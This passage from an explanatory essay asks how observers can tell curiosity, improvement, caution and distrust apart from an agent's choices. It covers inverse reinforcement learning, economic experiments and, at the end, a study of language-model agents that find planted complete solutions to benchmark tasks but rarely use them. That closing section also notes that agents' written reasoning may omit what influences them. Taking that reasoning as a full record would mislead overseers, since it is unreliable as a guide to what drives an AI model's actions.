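| Curious | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Known |
| Over-optimistic | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

This works only because the list is limited to four agents. An agent that is both distrustful and curious would open the unknown box in every column, as the over-optimistic agent does. To tell the two apart, the experimenter would have to give the guarantee and reveal the result in the same round. The distrustful and curious agent would then take the known box, while the over-optimistic agent would still open the unknown one.

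### Beliefs and values together

An agent's choice depends on both its utilities and its probabilities, but an observer sees only the choice. More data of the same kind may not help the observer separate the two. If the curious and over-optimistic agents play a thousand one-round games in which the known box's reward varies, both will choose the known box whenever its reward is more than 0.6, so a model of either agent will fit the choices of both perfectly.

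Manski (2004), in *Measuring Expectations*, gives the example of the ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers a responder part of a sum of money and both get nothing if the responder refuses. Proposers often offer half, and experimenters have taken this as evidence that people care about fairness. Manski imagines proposers who either want the most for themselves or care equally about both players' payoffs, and who hold one of three beliefs about which offers a responder will accept. With $12 to divide, the selfish proposers would offer $3 under one belief and $6 under the other two, while the fair-minded ones would offer $6 under two of the beliefs and $8 under the third. Four of the six types offer half, and two of those four are selfish.

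### Inferring what an agent wants

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of working out an agent's rewards from its behaviour. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) assume that the agent behaves optimally and describe all the rewards that would make its behaviour optimal. There are many, and they always include a reward that is the same whatever the agent does. An agent with that reward cares about nothing, so any behaviour is optimal for it, including a lifetime of exploring.

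Ng and Russell suggest choosing the candidate reward that makes the observed behaviour look most clearly better than the alternatives. This gives a definite answer, but it can be wrong. The improver with two rounds left prefers the unknown box by less than 0.01, so a method that favours rewards under which preferences are clear could easily overstate how much the improver wants to open that box.

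Watching the agent in several environments can narrow the candidates further. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) distinguish ambiguity that no observation can remove from ambiguity that can be removed by choosing better environments. For example, doubling all of an agent's rewards doesn't change what it prefers, so nobody can detect the difference from its behaviour. Amin and Singh argue that removing the second kind of ambiguity gives as full a description of the agent's rewards as possible.

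*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) shows that an agent's behaviour in a single environment leaves much about its rewards undetermined. The agent chooses partly at random but picks better actions more often. With ten situations and two actions in each, its rewards consist of 20 numbers. The observer learns only how often the agent picks one action over the other in each situation, which gives ten numbers. The other ten depend on how much the agent values being in each situation, and any such values would fit the same behaviour.

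"Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning" proves that observing an agent's choices under two discount rates, or in two sufficiently different environments, can determine its rewards up to a constant if those rewards stay the same. Each choice reflects both what the agent gets now and what it expects to get later, and changing the weight of later rewards separates the two. The Horizon task applies the same idea by varying the number of free choices.

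But the theorem assumes that the observer knows the environment and that the agent plans for that same environment. The distrustful agent plans for a different one, so an observer who assumes that it believes the 0.55 will conclude that it gets pleasure worth at least 0.05 from opening the unknown box, when it gets none.

### Without assuming that the agent is rational

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops the assumption that the agent is good at getting what it wants. It describes an agent by its rewards and a planner, which turns those rewards into behaviour and includes all the agent's biases and mistakes. It also assumes the observer knows what the agent would do in every situation.

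Even then, the behaviour is consistent with any rewards, because a planner could ignore the rewards and always produce that behaviour. Watching the agent in more environments doesn't solve this problem, although it can when the agent is rational.

One might expect simplicity to settle the matter. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that would state it. They find that three absurd explanations are among the simplest for any behaviour:

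1. The agent wants nothing and follows a fixed rule.
2. The agent wants to do exactly what it does, and always succeeds.
3. The agent wants to avoid doing exactly what it does, and always fails.

Any explanation has to contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour, and these three contain little else. Reversing both the rewards and the planner does not make an explanation more complicated, so an agent that keeps opening unknown boxes may love knowledge and pursue it well, or hate knowledge and reliably choose what it hates most. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, less formally, that any explanation we would accept must be more complicated than the absurd ones, because it has to specify exactly how strong each human bias is.

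Nobody takes the hater of knowledge seriously. Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this that people share assumptions about what others want and how well they plan, which they can't have learned from observation alone. They call these "normative assumptions" and think a few simple ones might be enough. Milder versions of the problem come up in research on exploration. Anderson's participants might have valued known odds, which is an explanation about rewards, or they might have planned badly, which is an explanation about the planner.

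### What kind of thing the agent values

*Agents Over Cartesian World Models*, a forum post, sorts agents by whether they value states of the environment, their own observations, their internal states or their actions. A diner who keeps trying new restaurants could be any of these four kinds of agent. The diner might want better dinners to exist, to experience new tastes, to know what the restaurants are like, or simply to be someone who tries things.

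*Agents Over Cartesian World Models* argues informally that behaviour usually can't show which motive an agent has. If we list what an agent would do after each observation and in each internal state, we can construct several kinds of utility function that all lead to the same list. In the post's example, Alice refuses to enter a perfect virtual world. This suggests that Alice cares about the real world, but Alice might instead care only about observations and strongly dislike the observation of going in.

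There are exceptions. If the whole environment is one switch, and an agent flips the switch at every opportunity even though it could leave it alone, then the agent can't care only about the switch's position. If it did, it would leave the switch in the position it preferred.

The post recommends guessing the simplest utility function or looking inside the agent. Armstrong and Mindermann's result casts doubt on the first suggestion, at least by their measure of simplicity. One possible explanation is always that the agent values taking exactly the actions it takes, and this explanation is always among the shortest.

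A wrong guess about what an agent values may not matter much until the agent's circumstances change. For example, the curious and over-optimistic agents behave identically until someone offers to reveal the result. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) derives bounds on what an agent might do in a new environment, given only its past behaviour and assuming it acts on a model of its world.

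### Acts with two purposes

An act can be useful both for its payoff and for what it reveals. *On the Exploration-Exploitation Tradeoff and Identifying Epistemic Actions in POMDPs*, a blog post, separates the two by calculating what an act would be worth if the agent never saw any results. Subtracting that from the act's full value gives its information value.

Information can have the same value in two games but explain the agent's choice in only one of them. Suppose two rounds are left and a known box pays 0.55. Opening the unknown box first would be worth 0.5 + 0.55 = 1.05 to an agent that never saw the result and 1.108 to one that did, so the information is worth 0.058. Opening the known box twice would earn 1.10, so the agent opens the unknown box only because of the information. If the known box pays 0.45 instead, the information is still worth 0.058, but the agent would open the unknown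 box even without it, because the unknown box pays more on average.

Two small simulated worlds in the post show a similar contrast. In one, the agent starts between two possible goals. The correct goal gives a reward of 1 and the wrong one a penalty of 10, and the agent can learn which is correct only at a spot further down, away from both. It first moves down twice, and these moves have no benefit except the information. In the other world, the goal is in one of three corners, and the agent can check a corner only by going there. Walking towards a corner brings the agent closer to a possible goal and also helps it learn where the goal is, so an observer can't say that the walk serves only one purpose.

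*On the Exploration-Exploitation Tradeoff and Identifying Epistemic Actions in POMDPs* concludes that identifying exploration requires a model of how the agent reasons. It mentions a 1994 study of Tetris, a game in which players fit falling pieces together. Players sometimes move a piece away from an obvious gap and then back. This looks like a mistake to someone who considers only the pieces' positions, but it makes sense if it helps the player think.

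### Exploration that needs no special motive

Some apparent exploration is just error. Suppose a player wants to open the better box but chooses at random a fifth of the time. With two rounds left, the unknown box is the better choice, but because of the random choices the player opens it in only 90% of games and seems slightly timid. With one round left, the known box is better, but the same errors lead the player to open the unknown one in 10% of games and seem slightly curious.

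Choices that look random to a researcher may still have reasons. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain that economists often treat such choices as the best ones available to someone who knows things the researcher doesn't. For example, a diner who tries a new restaurant may have had a tip from a friend.

Teodorescu and Erev (2013), in *On the Decision to Explore New Alternatives*, tested whether error could explain why people explore too much in some situations and too little in others. Twenty students, who were not told how the payoffs worked, played two 100-round games, choosing from 144 unmarked keys. A key paid or cost something only the first time a student pressed it. In the "Rare Treasures" game, a new key cost 1 shekel nine times in ten and otherwise paid 10, for an average gain of 0.1. In the "Rare Disasters" game, a new key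 paid 1 shekel nine times in ten and otherwise cost 10, for an average loss of 0.1.

By the last 20 rounds, students pressed a new key 69% of the time in the disaster game and 31% of the time in the treasure game. Fifteen of the 20 students explored more in the disaster game, and only two explored more in the treasure game. If they had been heading for the best strategy and making random mistakes on the way, they would have pressed more new keys in the treasure game.

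Teodorescu and Erev explain this by supposing that people rely on a few past experiences. Someone who remembers five new keys has a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of remembering no rare outcome. A person who remembers none recalls only losses in the treasure game and stops exploring, but recalls only gains in the disaster game and keeps exploring.

Judged on one game alone, the same students could have seemed fearful or averse to unknown odds in the treasure game and reckless or curious in the disaster game, so a stable trait of either kind can't be the main explanation. They may still have been trying to improve their results. In Teodorescu and Erev's model, people sometimes explore just to gather information, and their reliance on small samples affects what they conclude from it.

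An agent may also explore, or not explore, out of habit. A diner who has tried somewhere new every Friday for years may keep doing so without wanting anything in particular from it, as may one who always goes to the same place. The clearest sign of habit is that the behaviour continues for a while after the reasons for it have changed.

### Tests that separate the motives

The table gives the effect that each change should have on an agent with only one motive.

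| Change | Improvement | Curiosity | Caution | Distrust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow more choices afterwards | Explores more | No change | Accepts somewhat more risk, up to a limit | Rechecks more if new results will last |
| Make the information useless | Stops exploring | Keeps exploring | Stops checking for danger | Stops rechecking |
| Remove the danger | Little change | Little change | Tries what it avoided and stops checking for danger | Little change |
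| Hand over the answer | Stops looking | Stops looking | Stops checking, and tries the option if it is safe | Checks anyway if it doubts the answer |
| Guarantee stability | Explores early, then stops | Still explores new things | Little change | Stops rechecking old options |
| Let chance arrange the options, not a seller | Little change | Little change | Little change | Looks less for hidden options and avoids fewer of those on offer |

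The best single test for telling curiosity from improvement is to make the information useless and see whether the person still explores. Someone who only wants relief from boredom will also keep exploring, but telling people the answer beforehand can help separate the two. A curious person who knows what is behind a door has less reason to open it, while a bored one may still want to go through. Someone who dislikes unknown odds will refuse to try an option but pay to be told about it, as in Anderson's experiment.

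Each test works only if the agent believes the change is real. Suppose a guarantee lowers the agent's estimate of the chance that the known box is empty from 50% to 25%. The agent still expects only 0.75 × 0.55, or about 0.41, from that box, so it opens the unknown one in the last round. An experimenter who assumed that the guarantee had removed all doubt would mistake this distrust for curiosity.

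We can't tell animals that their surroundings are guaranteed to be safe and unchanging, so they have to learn this from experience. That takes time, and they may lose interest while they learn, as the timid mice did.

Results may also depend on the task. In Xu and colleagues' study, the children with unpredictable lives explored less than others in the slot machine game but not in the orchard game. A score from one game may therefore reflect how someone plays that game rather than how willing they are to explore in general. Fitting a more detailed model to the same choices doesn't necessarily help. Shen and Dayan could recover a simulated mouse's interest in an object, but not whether the mouse expected danger or gave danger extra weight.

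### Asking the agent and looking inside it

The easiest way to find out what people believe is often to ask them. If someone who opens the unknown box in the last round says there is a 10% chance that the known box is empty, that doubt is enough to explain the choice. If they say they are certain the known box will pay 0.55, something else must explain it.

Manski argues that economists should measure people's beliefs much more often. They usually assume particular beliefs, often correct ones, and then infer people's preferences from their choices. In earlier work on education, Manski showed how this can go wrong. Young people may ignore their own ability when they estimate how much more they would earn with further schooling. A researcher who assumes that they take it into account may wrongly conclude that they don't care about earnings.

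Since the early 1990s, surveys have increasingly asked people for the probabilities they give to events in their own lives, such as losing a job. Manski also suggests letting people give a range of probabilities, which would help distinguish someone who thinks a bet on a yellow ball has poor odds from someone who has no idea what the odds are.

People may be less reliable about their motives than about their beliefs. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that the order of questions can change how people assess their own values. Someone who opened the box on a whim might well say afterwards that they were curious.

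Conversation may still reveal things that actions don't. *Behavioral Inference at Scale* (2025) reports that agents' motivations in a navigation task could be inferred almost perfectly from their actions, but their belief systems could be inferred less than half the time. Neutral agents could continue indefinitely without revealing their beliefs. The paper suggests asking agents to justify their choices or respond to hypothetical cases, and having them compete or negotiate.

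Measurements inside an agent can also help, but only if we know what they measure. Akiti and colleagues linked certain dopamine neurons to caution in mice, but this didn't show which kind of fear the mice had. The problem is easier with a machine whose designers gave it a separate reward for learning. The designers can set the weight of that reward to zero and see whether the machine still explores.

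### Agents that find the answer and ignore it

Most of these tests measure whether an agent looks, but an agent can look, find something valuable and not use it. *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (Engländer, Althammer and colleagues, 2026) reports this behaviour in language-model agents, which are programs that use a language model to issue commands to a computer, read the output and decide what to do next.

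The researchers took three sets of test tasks and left a complete solution to each task where the agent was likely to come across it. Terminal-Bench has command-line tasks, SWE-Bench Verified has bugs to fix in real software, and AppWorld has everyday jobs in simulated apps, such as managing email and calendars. In the first two, the solution was a file in the agent's working folder. In AppWorld, it was a command documented on the help page as returning the complete solution. The researchers counted a solution as found if it appeared in the output the agent received, and as used if the agent then issued a command that referred to it.

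| Tasks | Runs in which the agent found the solution | Runs in which it used the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | 79–81% | 37–50% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 53–98% | 6–17% |
| AppWorld | 91–100% | 0.3–6% |

The ranges cover three models: gpt-oss-120b, GLM-4.7 and a version of Command A Reasoning with extra training. These models date from 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

These agents would seem like good explorers to someone who measured only how much they looked around. The tasks were also hard enough for the solutions to be useful, since gpt-oss-120b succeeded on 40% to 46% of attempts without the solutions.

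To test whether the agents suspected a trap, Engländer and colleagues had another language model classify the agents' written reasoning over the three turns after they saw a solution they never used. It found no suspicion, and a preference for working independently in at most 5% of cases. Usually the agents either didn't mention the solution or mentioned it and went on to something else. The researchers checked 50 of these classifications, and the quoted evidence was correct each time. This is good evidence against suspicion, though an agent's written reasoning may leave out some of what influences the agent.

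The agents could also use the solutions. When the researchers put the solution in the task instructions on Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b succeeded 76% of the time, compared with 44.5% without it. When they told it to find and run the solution file, it did so 95% of the time. Just asking it to reflect on what it had seen when the file first appeared raised its use of the solution from 37% to 53%.

A more conspicuous name made no difference. On SWE-Bench, a file whose name said that it solved this specific task and should be read first got no more attention than one called "SOLUTION". But several other things did affect how often agents used what they found:

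- With more reasoning before each step, gpt-oss-120b used the solution in 37% of Terminal-Bench runs, compared with 11% at the lowest setting.
- An instruction to investigate every file raised use from 23% to 37%. It also raised success on the original tasks, where there was no solution to find, from 40% to 44.5%.
- A special tool for editing files made agents less likely to use a solution they had found, although it improved their overall success.

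Engländer and colleagues suggest that training teaches agents to look for particular information and act on it, but not to notice what they weren't looking for. In the examples agents learn from, the environment rarely contradicts the plan. This would make much of their searching closer to habit than curiosity. The researchers tried three kinds of training to correct this, and none made agents use the solutions more often.

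They say the agents lack "environmental curiosity", the ability to recognise and investigate unexpected but relevant observations. This is different from curiosity in Haziza's sense. The solution would have helped the agent with its task, so an improver with no interest in knowledge would have opened it too. The experiment therefore can't show whether these agents want knowledge for its own sake. It shows that they often fail to recognise useful information when they have it, and an agent would need that ability whatever its motive for exploring.

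*Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026) argues that current language-model agents vary what they do by sampling at random from a fixed set of tendencies, not out of curiosity. It reserves the word "curiosity" for systems that keep a predictive model of what they are investigating, improve it as they go and use it to choose what to do next. Engländer and colleagues found that making gpt-oss-120b's sampling more random had almost no effect on how often it used the solutions, which fits the distinction between sampling and curiosity.

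This definition depends on how a system works, which is an advantage if behaviour can't settle the question. But an improver could also keep such a model and use it to decide where to look, so a system might meet the definition and still want knowledge only for what it could do with it.
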